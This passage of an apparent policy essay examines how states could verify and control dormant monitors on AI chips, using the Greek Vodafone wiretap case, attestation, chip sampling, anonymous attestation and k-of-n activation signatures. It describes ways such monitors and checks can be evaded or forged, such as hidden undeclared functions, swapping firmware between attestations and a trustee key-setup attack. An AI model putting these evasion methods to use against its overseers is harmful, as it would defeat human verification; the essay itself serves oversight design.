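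Recording also creates an archive that could be stolen. The proposed device records incoming traffic after the data centre has decrypted it, and the operator must keep the recordings for as long as the agreement requires. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the operator stores the keys with the recordings, so a thief who copied the whole archive could still read it.

Owners have the most control when monitoring is optional software. Petrie and Aarne describe programs that run on the ordinary processors managing the AI chips and use attestation to show which software and data a developer loaded. In 2025 two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on such products. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that even built-in FlexHEG verification would be voluntary in a similar sense, because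 users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. The ability to refuse protects against surveillance, but it also lets an owner run a forbidden job without the software, so the agreement would have to attach consequences to refusal.

| Arrangement | Time to activate | Secret activation | Testing beforehand | Can the choice be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty socket | Weeks with devices in storage; otherwise months or years | Very hard on a large scale | Only on sample devices | Yes, by removing the device |
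| Hardware without firmware | Days to weeks if the firmware is ready; otherwise at least three to six months | Needs the signing key and a way to install the update | Circuits only, except at pilot sites | Yes, but rollback protection may make it depend on a new signature |
| Firmware disabled by a signed setting | Minutes to days | Easiest for anyone with the keys and remote access | Yes, in short drills | Yes, as long as the chip can record further changes |
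| Firmware disabled by a fuse | Minutes to days | Hard if burning the fuse requires physical access | Not in full without burning the fuse | No |
| Local recording without reporting | Almost immediate | Recording is already on; secret reporting is hard if the operator sees all output | Continuous | Future recording can stop, but copies may survive |
| Optional software | Hours to days for willing owners; no limit for others | Needs control of the owner's systems | Yes, in full | Yes, by uninstalling it |

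Apart from Petrie's three to six months, these times are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

An empty socket with monitors in storage seems the best choice for states that don't trust each other and can wait a few weeks. It is cheap to maintain, which matters because Petrie and Aarne guess that, in ordinary circumstances, a monitor should add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of the hardware. Its main weakness is that a cheat can disconnect an added device more easily than one inside the chip. A signed setting makes sense only if the states expect to need the monitor at a few hours' notice, and it makes them depend heavily on whoever controls the keys.

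### The Greek wiretapping case

The best-documented misuse of a dormant monitoring function happened in a Greek telephone network. In Greece, as in most countries, police with a warrant can have a phone company copy a suspect's calls at the switch, the computer that connects callers. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs from parliamentary testimony and company documents how intruders used this function to spy on the Greek government.

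Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile operator, used Ericsson switches. Ericsson's interception system had two parts. Software in the switch copied the calls, and an optional management system let staff enter each authorised tap. Both parts kept lists of taps, so an auditor could compare them and find any tap that nobody had authorised. In early 2003 Vodafone upgraded its switches to a release that included the copying software, which made them able to tap calls. It had not bought the management system, so it lacked the standard tool for ordering and auditing taps.

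Vodafone and Ericsson disagreed about whether Vodafone knew this. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* reproduces a 2006 *Wall Street Journal* report in which Vodafone said that Ericsson had never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece. Ericsson's head in Greece testified that Ericsson had informed Vodafone through its sales staff and manuals. According to the same report, an operator had to spend millions of dollars on extra hardware, software and passwords to use the function.

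In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed software on three of Vodafone's switches. The software ran the copying function directly, kept its targets off the official list and hid itself from the company's staff. It sent copies of calls on about 100 phones to 14 prepaid phones, where the intruders could listen to them and probably record them. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

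Nobody noticed for more than five months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update interfered with text message forwarding. The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the targeted numbers in a routine copy of the switch's memory and told Vodafone on 4 March that someone had installed unauthorised software. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders, and investigators lost the chance to locate the prepaid phones while they were in use.

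On 9 March Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found dead in an apparent suicide. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had connected his death to the tapping or identified the intruders. By then much of the evidence had been lost. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days because billing data had priority for storage. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the switches, which erased their logs, and it had no backups. It also destroyed one site's visitors' book under its normal six-month retention rule. In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

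A presidential decree on the procedures for lawful interception also came late, taking effect on 10 March 2005, two years after the upgrade. Vodafone ordered Ericsson's lawful-interception software that October.

### Dormancy or the missing audit

Vodafone might not have discovered the taps even if it had bought the management system along with the function. The standard audit compared authorised taps with the switch's official list, and the intruders had kept their targets off that list. No taps had been authorised and none were listed, so the audit would have found no discrepancy. An audit is unreliable if its evidence comes from a machine that an intruder controls.

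Engineers discovered the taps because a side effect, the undelivered messages, led them to examine a copy of the memory away from the switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the switch can't alter the evidence. They add that Vodafone and Ericsson had enough information to discover the intrusion much earlier. For example, a statistical analysis of the call logs might have shown that calls to the prepaid phones coincided with calls on the targeted ones.

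Dormancy also helped the intruders, by giving them a working interception function that they would otherwise have had to write. Vodafone had little reason to assign anyone to watch for misuse of a function that it wasn't using and, by its own account, didn't know it had. Yet dormancy should have made an intrusion easier to recognise. A single copied call reveals misuse if the function should never run, whereas an auditor of a switch with hundreds of lawful taps has to work out which ones lack a warrant. Vodafone couldn't benefit from this because nothing independent of the switches was checking for copied calls. The lack of an independent audit was therefore the more serious fault, though dormancy made the damage easier to do.

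Vodafone's switches most resembled a chip with its firmware installed but disabled. Passwords and the absence of equipment that Vodafone had not bought were supposed to keep the copying function off, but the intruders bypassed both. A fuse would have stopped them only if the copying function had depended on a circuit that the fuse controlled.

If Ericsson had left the function out of the 2003 release, the switches would have been closer to a server with an empty socket or a processor without firmware. The intruders would have had to write or steal the function. They might have managed it, as their software already had about 6,500 lines of code, but adding more would have increased the chance of a mistake like the one that exposed them. Requiring software to be signed would have been a further obstacle.

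If the function had been optional software, Vodafone's staff would have had to install it themselves, and the company could not plausibly have claimed ignorance of it. Local recording would have been the worst choice, because a phone switch that stored everyone's calls in case a court later asked for them would have let the intruders take conversations from before they broke in.

### The 2024 intrusions into US telecom networks

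Intruders also target interception systems that are in regular use. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had compromised the networks of several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

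According to ABC News' *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says*, the hackers' interest in court-ordered requests suggested that they may have been trying to compromise surveillance programmes such as those under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies monitor suspected agents of foreign powers. Fortune (2024) reported in December that officials thought the hackers had wanted broader access to the country's telecommunications. After months of investigation, the authorities still didn't know how many victims there were or whether the hackers remained in the networks.

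These accounts show that regular use under court orders is not enough to keep intruders away from interception data. They don't establish that the hackers operated the interception function itself, as the intruders in Athens did, or that an audit failed. A system in use also accumulates records that a dormant one doesn't have. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of court-ordered taps, for instance, to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

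This complicates the case for auditing, because an auditor needs a list of authorised taps to recognise an unauthorised one. The audit record for an AI monitor should therefore contain only what an auditor needs to judge whether each use was authorised, such as the device, the time and the approvers' signatures, and should leave out the monitor's readings. In response to the intrusions, CISA (2024) and its partners issued guidance to help operators see what was happening in their networks ("visibility") and keep intruders out ("hardening").

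### Installing the audit first

Given these cases, nobody should install a monitoring function until an independent audit of it is working. If both arrive in the same update, the function should be unable to run until the audit has passed a test. The audit must be able to detect any use of the function, check whether the approvers authorised it, and alert the parties if they did not.

The audit should run on separate equipment and look for the effects of monitoring, such as outgoing data, because the monitor's own list of its activities may be false. Several parties should hold copies of the results, and someone has to read them. The parties also need to keep their copies long enough. The Greek taps ran for about seven months, so five days of logs could have covered only a small part of that time. The parties should agree in advance to preserve the evidence before removing anything suspicious.

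The ten states could first put a passive optical splitter on the line that will carry the monitor's reports, so that the operator and the other parties each receive a copy of everything sent. They would then send a test signal and confirm that everyone had received it before technicians fitted the monitor. As long as the monitor was supposed to be off, the line should be silent, and any signal would be a reason to investigate. Cankaya and colleagues use splitters in a similar way, in a design that doesn't require both sides to trust any single processor.

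A splitter covers only the line it is attached to. It can't show what a monitor is collecting, or whether data is leaving by another route. This is a bigger problem for a monitor inside the AI chip than for a separate device with one outgoing cable, because the internal monitor's reports could be hidden in the chip's ordinary traffic. The rule therefore gives states another reason to prefer an empty socket.

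It comes too late for hardware already in service, such as the H100 with its built-in counters, where it can apply only to new firmware. Each update should include a plain list of the functions it adds, and any monitoring function should come with its audit, so that no operator ends up in the position Vodafone described.

The rule makes the system somewhat less reliable, because a broken audit prevents a working monitor from starting. Suppose the states activate monitors at 1,000 sites, and the monitor and the audit each work at 99 per cent of them. If the faults are independent, monitors will fail to start at about 20 sites instead of 10. The states could let a monitor run without its audit in an emergency, but then anyone who wanted to misuse the monitor would have a reason to break the audit first. Sending inspectors to the sites without a running monitor until engineers repair the equipment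 would be slower but safer.

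## Proving what a chip is running and that monitoring is off

Since a splitter can't show what a monitor is doing, outsiders also need evidence from the device itself. They usually get it through attestation, the device's signed statement of what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general model of attestation that doesn't depend on the make of processor. Employees of Intel and Huawei helped write it, so American and Chinese companies already share a vocabulary for this work.

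### How a device reports its state

Suppose one of the ten states wants to confirm that a monitor in another state's data centre is off. Attestation takes five steps:

1. At manufacture, the maker puts a private key in the device, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.
2. When the device starts, a small program fixed in the hardware calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on. The device keeps the hashes in a record that later software can add to but can't rewrite.
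3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the device has to include in its reply. This stops anyone from replaying an old report from a day when the firmware was different.
4. The device signs the hashes and the random number with its private key and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with reference values, a published list of the hashes that approved firmware produces. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails.

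Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data centre chips, runs this check daily or on demand and tells the owner whether each chip passed. The service's attestation feature works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation.

If a signed file switches on a dormant monitor, the firmware and its hash are the same whether the monitor is on or off. The device therefore also has to measure the file, including its number, and record any change made since start-up. *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), industry guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium, likewise has devices measure their configuration along with their code.

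### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report shows that a device with a certified key loaded firmware with the reported hashes when it last started, and that the device is responding now. It doesn't show that the firmware is harmless, because a hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. It leaves out any part that nobody measured, such as a separate processor on the network card. It also can't show that the circuits match their published design, or that nobody has copied the key.

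All of this depends on the first program to run, because nothing has measured it. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware at this stage could hide that it is malicious. They propose taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the program. Makers often burn this program permanently into the chip, so an update can't fix any flaw in it.

The report also covers only one moment, so someone could restart the chip with different firmware an hour later and restore the approved version before the next check. Baker and colleagues list several ways to detect this. The verifier could send its questions at random times and require quick answers, though this may be impossible if the site has no outside connection. Electricity meters could help confirm that the chip had run without interruption. A hardware counter that can only go up could count every clock cycle in which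 the chip ran without approved firmware.

These proposed measures are meant to show that firmware needed for verification is always present, but the counter could also show that monitoring is off. If it counted the cycles in which monitoring firmware ran, an unchanged count would show that the declared monitor had stayed off since the last check. An inspector could read the counter during a visit, so this would work at a disconnected site.

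Harack and colleagues suggest a faster version of the random questions, in which all the key hardware answers a signed challenge every few seconds, leaving very little time for tampering. But they warn that a missed answer is not reliable evidence of tampering, because AI chips often break down. If 5 per cent of a million chips failed each year, about 137 would stop answering every day, and someone would have to find out why.

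### Why "off" is harder to prove than "on"

A monitor's operators can show that it is on by giving it a known computation and checking that it returns the right count. A few correct answers are good evidence. No such test can show that a device is not monitoring, because it might be monitoring in a way the test doesn't cover. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general problem in verification. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but to show that it lacks a capability it may have to produce a lot of varied evidence.

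Attestation covers the declared monitor, but a maker or government that wanted to spy in secret would more likely add a second, undeclared function, much as the intruders in Athens kept their taps off the switch's official list. This function could be in the approved firmware, in a circuit on the chip or elsewhere in the server. Designs that don't rely on the chip's own report have a similar problem. Cankaya and colleagues aim to prove that a known cluster ran no undeclared work, but they don't cover undeclared hardware.

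Accounting for computing power works for detecting hidden training runs but is of little use for detecting a hidden monitor. Known chips have limited computing power, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less can be left for forbidden work. But a hidden monitor needs hardly any. Copying a few counters would use too little to stand out from the normal variation of a busy chip.

An operator normally has to convince a foreign state that it is keeping the rules, but when the question is whether a monitor is off, the chip's maker and the states that control activation have to convince the operator. This makes checking easier in one way, because the operator has the device in its own building and can watch the cables, measure the power or take a unit apart. But it weakens attestation, because the operator may have to trust a key installed by the company it suspects.

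### Open designs and reproducible firmware

To rule out a hidden function in the firmware, the states need to read the source code and confirm that the chip runs that code and nothing else. Reproducible firmware lets them confirm what the chip runs. The developers publish the source and the exact build instructions, and each state compiles the code on its own machines. If the resulting files are identical, each state can compare its file's hash with the one in the device's report. Ordinary builds often differ in trivial ways, for example because the compiler inserts the date, so the developers have to remove these differences first. The states must also check the compiler, which could insert malicious code that isn't in the source.

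Reading the code is realistic only if it is short. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines, and that people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny. Some hypervisors, programs that keep the different jobs on a computer apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system for a monitor could also be small, because it needs no graphics and few drivers. Engineers have mathematically proved that the code of one existing system, seL4, correctly implements its specification. Aarne and Petrie suggest seL4 as a possible component, along with OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the security hardware in a chip. These projects have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

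Reviewers may miss a deliberate weakness even when a design is published. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. They think flaws in physical defences, such as tamper-resistant enclosures, might be even harder to spot because the science is less developed. They therefore suggest rival states design these parts together and make each other justify every choice.

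Baker and colleagues add that a chip could contain a genuine open security design as a decoy while other circuits perform the chip's actual functions. Hardware also has no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. Turning a circuit description into a chip layout can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and repeating the process may produce a different layout, so someone has to inspect the finished chips.

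### Taking sample chips apart

To inspect a chip fully, engineers strip it layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design. This destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. A complete picture might destroy 100 chips. The method also requires the copies to be identical, which Harack and colleagues say nobody knows how to prove.

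Simpler chips are much easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues say that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips whose features are much larger than those on today's most advanced chips. A separate guarantee processor could be simple enough to inspect this way, though it would probably be slower. If the monitor has to be inside the AI chip, this method would not work. Inspectors could scan just the chip's security section, but they would miss anything hidden elsewhere.

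Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If someone has compromised *n* devices, and inspectors pick each device with probability *p* and always recognise a compromised one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1,000 compromised devices and a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the right figure but mistakenly describe the formula as the chance of picking none, which is about 37 per cent.

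| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one if inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | If they test 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Actual detection rates would be lower, because inspectors will miss some altered devices. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would also let inspectors limit the most thorough imaging to part of the sample. If inspectors image one in ten of the sampled devices, and only imaging can reveal the hidden circuit, the effective sampling rate falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices is then only about 9.5 per cent.

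Sampling protects much better against mass surveillance than against targeted spying. A maker that built a secret monitor into the standard design would put it in every chip, so a single thorough inspection could reveal it. But an intelligence agency that altered one chip on its way to a particular laboratory would almost certainly escape detection, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

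Aarne and Petrie propose shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging and assigning them to customers at random, to make it harder for an attacker to steer an altered batch to a chosen buyer. However, if an attacker altered 1,000 devices out of a million, a laboratory that received 10,000 at random would still get about ten altered ones.

Someone could also alter a device after installation, so inspections have to continue. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site visits as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as less established but intrusive only during set-up. Both can confirm that the right devices are in place, but neither shows what is inside a chip, so inspectors would still have to take some chips away. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction. Imaging them first would avoid sacrificing working chips,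 but the owner could influence the sample by choosing which chips to report as broken.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states that can't agree on one design could put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device could release data only when both processors produced the same output, so a hidden function in one couldn't send anything by itself. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. The second processor might raise the cost of the security parts from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

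This arrangement also makes the hardware less reliable. In one version the device locks itself whenever the outputs differ, so a fault in a monitor that was supposed to be off could stop the AI chip from working.

### Anonymous reports and counting chips

A verifier can recognise a device that always signs its reports with the same key. Over several months, the verifier could learn when a state replaced its chips, how often they failed and perhaps which ones it had moved. It doesn't need this information to check whether the monitors are off.

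Designers of personal computers faced the same problem with the trusted platform module, a security chip that can attest to a computer's software. Early versions relied on an outside authority to certify an identity for each chip. According to *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), the main drawback is that the authority knows which computer it has certified. If the authority shares its records with the verifier, the verifier can also identify the computer.

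Group signatures let a verifier confirm that a genuine chip signed a report without learning which one. According to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026), the cryptographers Chaum and van Heyst proposed them so that a member could sign anonymously on behalf of a group. Each member has a different private key, but one public key confirms all their signatures. A group manager issues the keys and can "open" a signature to identify the signer. Rival states would be reluctant to give one another that power.

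Direct anonymous attestation removes that power. The device uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. According to *Scrappy* (2023), even the group manager can't tell which device made a signature.

If reports are completely anonymous, nobody can tell whether two of them came from the same device, so the devices can't be counted. A state that had to show that all of its 125,000 monitors were off could use one inactive monitor to produce every report while the others were running. Random challenges don't prevent this, because one device can answer many of them.

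Some versions of direct anonymous attestation offer a compromise, using a label called a basename. Each signature includes a tag that the device calculates from its private key and the basename, so the same device always produces the same tag for the same basename. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) states that two signatures from one device are unlinkable if and only if their basenames differ. The ten states could use "week 1" as the first basename, then "week 2". Within a week, the verifier would count the different tags and ignore repeats. All the tags would change the next week, so the verifier couldn't follow a device from one week to the next.

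This compromise still tells the verifier how many chips there are, which may be the fact a state most wants to hide. The verifier could also link two sets of reports by reusing an old basename, so the devices should reject any basename that isn't on an agreed schedule. If only 124,990 tags arrived, the verifier would know that ten monitors were missing but not which ones, so it would have to rely on the owner to find them.

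Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude a compromised device. Brickell and Li (2007) explain in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that the original scheme could exclude a device only after someone had extracted its private key and published it widely. To exclude a device that was only suspected of being compromised, the states had to allow some linking of its signatures. Brickell and Li's scheme, EPID, lets a manager exclude the device that made a particular signature without knowing its key. Other devices then have to prove that they didn't make that signature. States could use this to exclude a monitor that had signed a false report without identifying the rest.

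Researchers have also found privacy flaws in direct anonymous attestation. In *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (2007), Leung, Chen and Mitchell discuss how the issuer could secretly mark credentials and work with a verifier to identify the devices. A Chinese operator would have reason to worry about this if an American company issued the credentials and the US government checked the reports. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found a vulnerability in an early version of the scheme, repaired it and proved the new version secure under their model's assumptions.

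Commercial data centres have moved away from anonymous attestation. Intel stopped supporting EPID in its newer server processors mainly because customers preferred a method that gave them more control and depended less on Intel. It shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. The replacement uses conventional certificates and lets other organisations run their own verification services.

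The ten states would probably make the same choice. They have to exchange device lists anyway, so hiding which chip signed a report gains them little, whereas relying on one foreign company would be a serious weakness. Anonymity would matter more for military sites, or if reports went to outsiders who didn't already have the lists.

### Updates and dependence on the maker

Attestation can fail when nothing is wrong. Operators usually install updates gradually, so some machines run the old version for a while. If the verifier accepts only the new version's hash from the start, every machine not yet updated fails the check. With 125,000 monitors and a steady ten-day rollout, 62,500 would be failing after five days.

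The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends that the verifier start accepting the new firmware version alongside the old one before the rollout begins, and stop accepting the old one once the rollout has succeeded. If engineers have to reverse the update, the verifier stops accepting the new version instead. While both are accepted, an owner can keep running old firmware with a known flaw, so the agreement should set a deadline for when the verifier must stop accepting the old version.

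With each update, the states also have to prove again that monitoring is off. They need to review the new source code and rebuild the firmware before adding its hash to the approved list. An update every three months would mean four reviews a year. If a security fix were urgent, the states would have to either leave a known vulnerability unpatched during the review or accept code they hadn't finished checking.

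Verification could also fail because a certificate has expired. In 2025 Jun Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's support forum whether Intel would replace a signing certificate before it expired on 21 May. Datachain's system checked dates strictly, so it could have rejected machines that had nothing wrong with them if Intel had been late. Intel issued a new certificate in time. A treaty's monitors would need a more dependable arrangement than asking on a support forum, especially if relations with the maker's home state had broken down.

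The company that makes a chip often verifies it too. In Fleet Intelligence, the chips' certificates trace back to Nvidia, Nvidia supplies the reference values, and an Nvidia service decides whether each chip passes. Owners can read the source code of the program that collects the measurements and save sample output to see what it sends. But if Nvidia released firmware with an undeclared monitor, the firmware's hash would be among Nvidia's reference values, so the chip would pass.

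Each of the ten states could reduce this dependence by running its own verification service with its own list of hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties that don't trust the maker's reference values work them out together by simulating a correct start-up in a protected computing environment. The states would still have to trust the keys that the maker put in the chips.

Researchers with physical access have broken attestation on current processors. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the H100 generation's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Anyone who defeated those protections could forge reports that a monitor was on or off. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues warn that fixing one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Until better hardware is in place, an operator checking whether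 a monitor is off should give more weight to its own readings from the outgoing cables than to the device's signed report.

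## Deciding who can switch monitoring on

An operator can check that a monitor is off today by watching its own cables, but whether the monitor stays off depends on whose signatures the device accepts. A phone normally accepts any update signed by its maker, so one company decides what the phone runs. For AI monitors, Petrie and Aarne propose *k*-of-*n* approval, in which a device accepts a change only if at least *k* of *n* named parties, called approvers, have signed it.

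### How a device counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a short piece of pseudocode. The device stores the number *k* and a list of approvers with their public keys. When a firmware file arrives with a set of signatures, the device takes these steps:

1. It calculates the hash of the file.
2. It looks up the first signer on its list. If the signer isn't there, it ignores the signature.
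3. If it has already counted a valid signature from that approver, it ignores this one too.
4. Otherwise it uses the approver's public key to check the signature against the hash, and adds one to the count if they match.
5. It moves on to the next signature. Once the count reaches *k*, it accepts the file. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

Suppose the ten states set *k* at six, and a file arrives with eight signatures. One comes from a ministry that isn't on the list, two come from the same state, and one was made on an earlier draft, which has a different hash. The device counts five valid signatures and rejects the file.

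The same check works for the small signed file that turns on a monitor already in place. The approvers can sign at different times, and the pseudocode has no step for withdrawing a signature. If five states sign an activation file during a crisis that then passes, a sixth could add the last required signature years later. The states could prevent this by giving each file an expiry date, or by signing a higher-numbered "off" file, after which the devices would reject the old one.

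### Separate signatures or one divided key

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each approver has its own key, and the device counts signatures. Alternatively, the approvers can each hold a share of a single key. The device then stores one public key, and any *k* of them can jointly produce a signature that matches it.

Organisers of online elections already divide keys so that no single official can decrypt the votes. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how the key holders, called trustees, set this up. In the simplest version, each trustee picks a secret number *s* and publishes *g*<sup>*s*</sup>, where *g* is a public value in a mathematical system that makes it infeasible to work back to *s*. Multiplying the published values together gives the public key. The matching private key is the sum of all the secrets, which nobody calculates, so every trustee has to take part in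 each decryption.

To let *k* trustees act without the rest, each trustee also hides its secret in a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 and gives every other trustee the polynomial's value at a different point. Any *k* of these values determine the polynomial, and so the secret, while *k* − 1 values reveal nothing about the secret. But the trustees have to exchange secret messages over several rounds, and even an expert may find the code hard to review.

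Benaloh and colleagues show how two dishonest trustees out of three could exploit a flaw in one published version of this set-up. The last to act waits until the others have published their values, *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>, then picks a secret *s* and publishes *g*<sup>*s*</sup> / (*K*<sub>1</sub>*K*<sub>2</sub>). The three values multiply to *g*<sup>*s*</sup>, so this trustee alone knows the whole private key, and the honest trustee's checks all pass. Requiring each trustee to prove that it knows its own secret prevents the attack.

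Separate signatures seem better for activating a monitor. They need no joint set-up and show which states approved, whereas a signature from a divided key usually doesn't reveal who took part. A divided key is more useful within a group, such as several small states that act as one approver.

Even with separate signatures, six states could secretly sign an activation file for one rival's data centre. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a state signed something, but showing that it did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that gives everything it signs a serial number, so that a gap in the numbers would point to a hidden signature. They leave the details to further research.

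### How many signatures to require

A higher *k* makes wrongful activation harder and proper activation less reliable. Suppose each key holder is available to sign with probability 0.95, and an intruder controls each key with probability 0.05. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* are available is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>

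where *p* is 0.95 and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. For 2-of-3 this is 3 × 0.95<sup>2</sup> × 0.05 + 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.993. Setting *p* to 0.05 gives the chance that an intruder controls enough keys to activate the monitor.

| Rule | Proper activation works | Intruder can activate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
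| 5-of-7 | 99.6% | 0.0006% |
| 6-of-10 | 99.99% | 0.0003% |
| 10-of-10 | 59.9% | Negligible |

Requiring two of three key holders instead of all three cuts the failure rate from about 14 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but makes wrongful activation 58 times as likely. Adding holders can improve both figures. A 5-of-7 rule still works with two holders missing, and an intruder has to control five keys to defeat it.

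### The cryptologists' lost key

In 2025 an online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research showed how an n-of-n rule can fail. The election used Helios, a system that encrypts votes. The election committee's three members each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two members could collude to read them.

After a month of voting, one of the three trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his private key, and nobody could count the votes. In its announcement, reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It voided the vote and started again. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that the rerun would need only two of the three keys. According to heise online's *WTF*, Yung resigned as a trustee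 and the association introduced a fixed procedure for handling keys.

Under the new rule, two trustees can read the votes without the third, which the old rule existed to prevent. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested requiring three of five trustees instead, which would survive two lost keys and still stop any two trustees from reading the votes on their own. Under the assumptions in the table, a 3-of-5 rule would work 99.9 per cent of the time and let an intruder in 0.12 per cent of the time.

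Losing a key would cause more trouble for states than for the cryptologists, who could vote again. A developer would not pause a training run while the states replaced a key. If every approver has to sign every update, the states also couldn't replace the key remotely, because the update would need a signature made with the lost key. Technicians would have to visit all 125,000 monitors. Under a 6-of-10 rule, six of the other nine states could sign the replacement.

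### When the key holders are governments

The figures in the table hold only if each key holder's failure to sign is independent of the others'. That is a fair assumption for lost keys, but governments mostly withhold signatures on purpose, and allies often do so together. Suppose three of seven key holders belong to one alliance and refuse as a group in 10 per cent of cases. The other four can't supply five signatures, so a 5-of-7 rule works at most 90 per cent of the time instead of 99.6. The alliance is most likely to refuse when the others suspect one of its members of breaking the cap, so the rule is least reliable when they most want the monitor on.

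Key thefts may not be independent either. If all seven governments store their keys in the same model of device, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw exposes them all, an intruder's chance of success is at least 1 per cent. That is more than 1,600 times the figure in the table. Benaloh and colleagues found this weakness in elections, where trustees typically run identical software and press the buttons they are told to press. Corrupted software can display everything a trustee expects to see while it leaks the key. Ideally, Benaloh and colleagues say, each trustee would bring its own hardware and independently written software, but they have not seen anyone do this. Governments employ cryptographers, so they could do it. Each should compile the firmware, calculate the hash and sign on its own equipment.

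Separate equipment does not protect against governments that choose to misuse the monitor. If five of the seven governments are close allies, they can switch it on whenever their leaders agree, so a 5-of-7 rule in effect requires only a single decision.

Counting blocs is therefore more useful than counting keys. If the largest bloc has *b* members, *k* must be greater than *b* so that the bloc cannot activate the monitor alone, and *n* − *k* must be at least *b* so that it cannot block activation alone. Both conditions can be met only if the bloc holds fewer than half of the keys. When ten states divide into two blocs of five, no value of *k* works. If *k* is five or less, either bloc can activate the monitor alone, and if *k* is six or more, either can block it. With two blocs of four and two neutral states, *k* can be five or six. At six, a bloc needs both neutral states to switch the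 monitor on and one of them to prevent it. The neutral states then decide most disputes, so both blocs would have strong reason to pressure them.

### Who gets a veto

Aarne and Petrie prefer to require unanimity among a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states. Manufacturers would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Every approver could veto any change, so rules would change only when all of them agreed that a risk was real. But Aarne and Petrie accept that the approver least worried about a risk would then determine how quickly the rules changed, and that a larger group would be slower and more likely to include someone with little concern about the risk.

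When a veto applies to rules that chips would have to obey, it protects a state from restrictions that its rivals want to impose. A veto over monitoring has a more obvious flaw, because a state that is secretly breaking the cap can use it to keep the monitor off.

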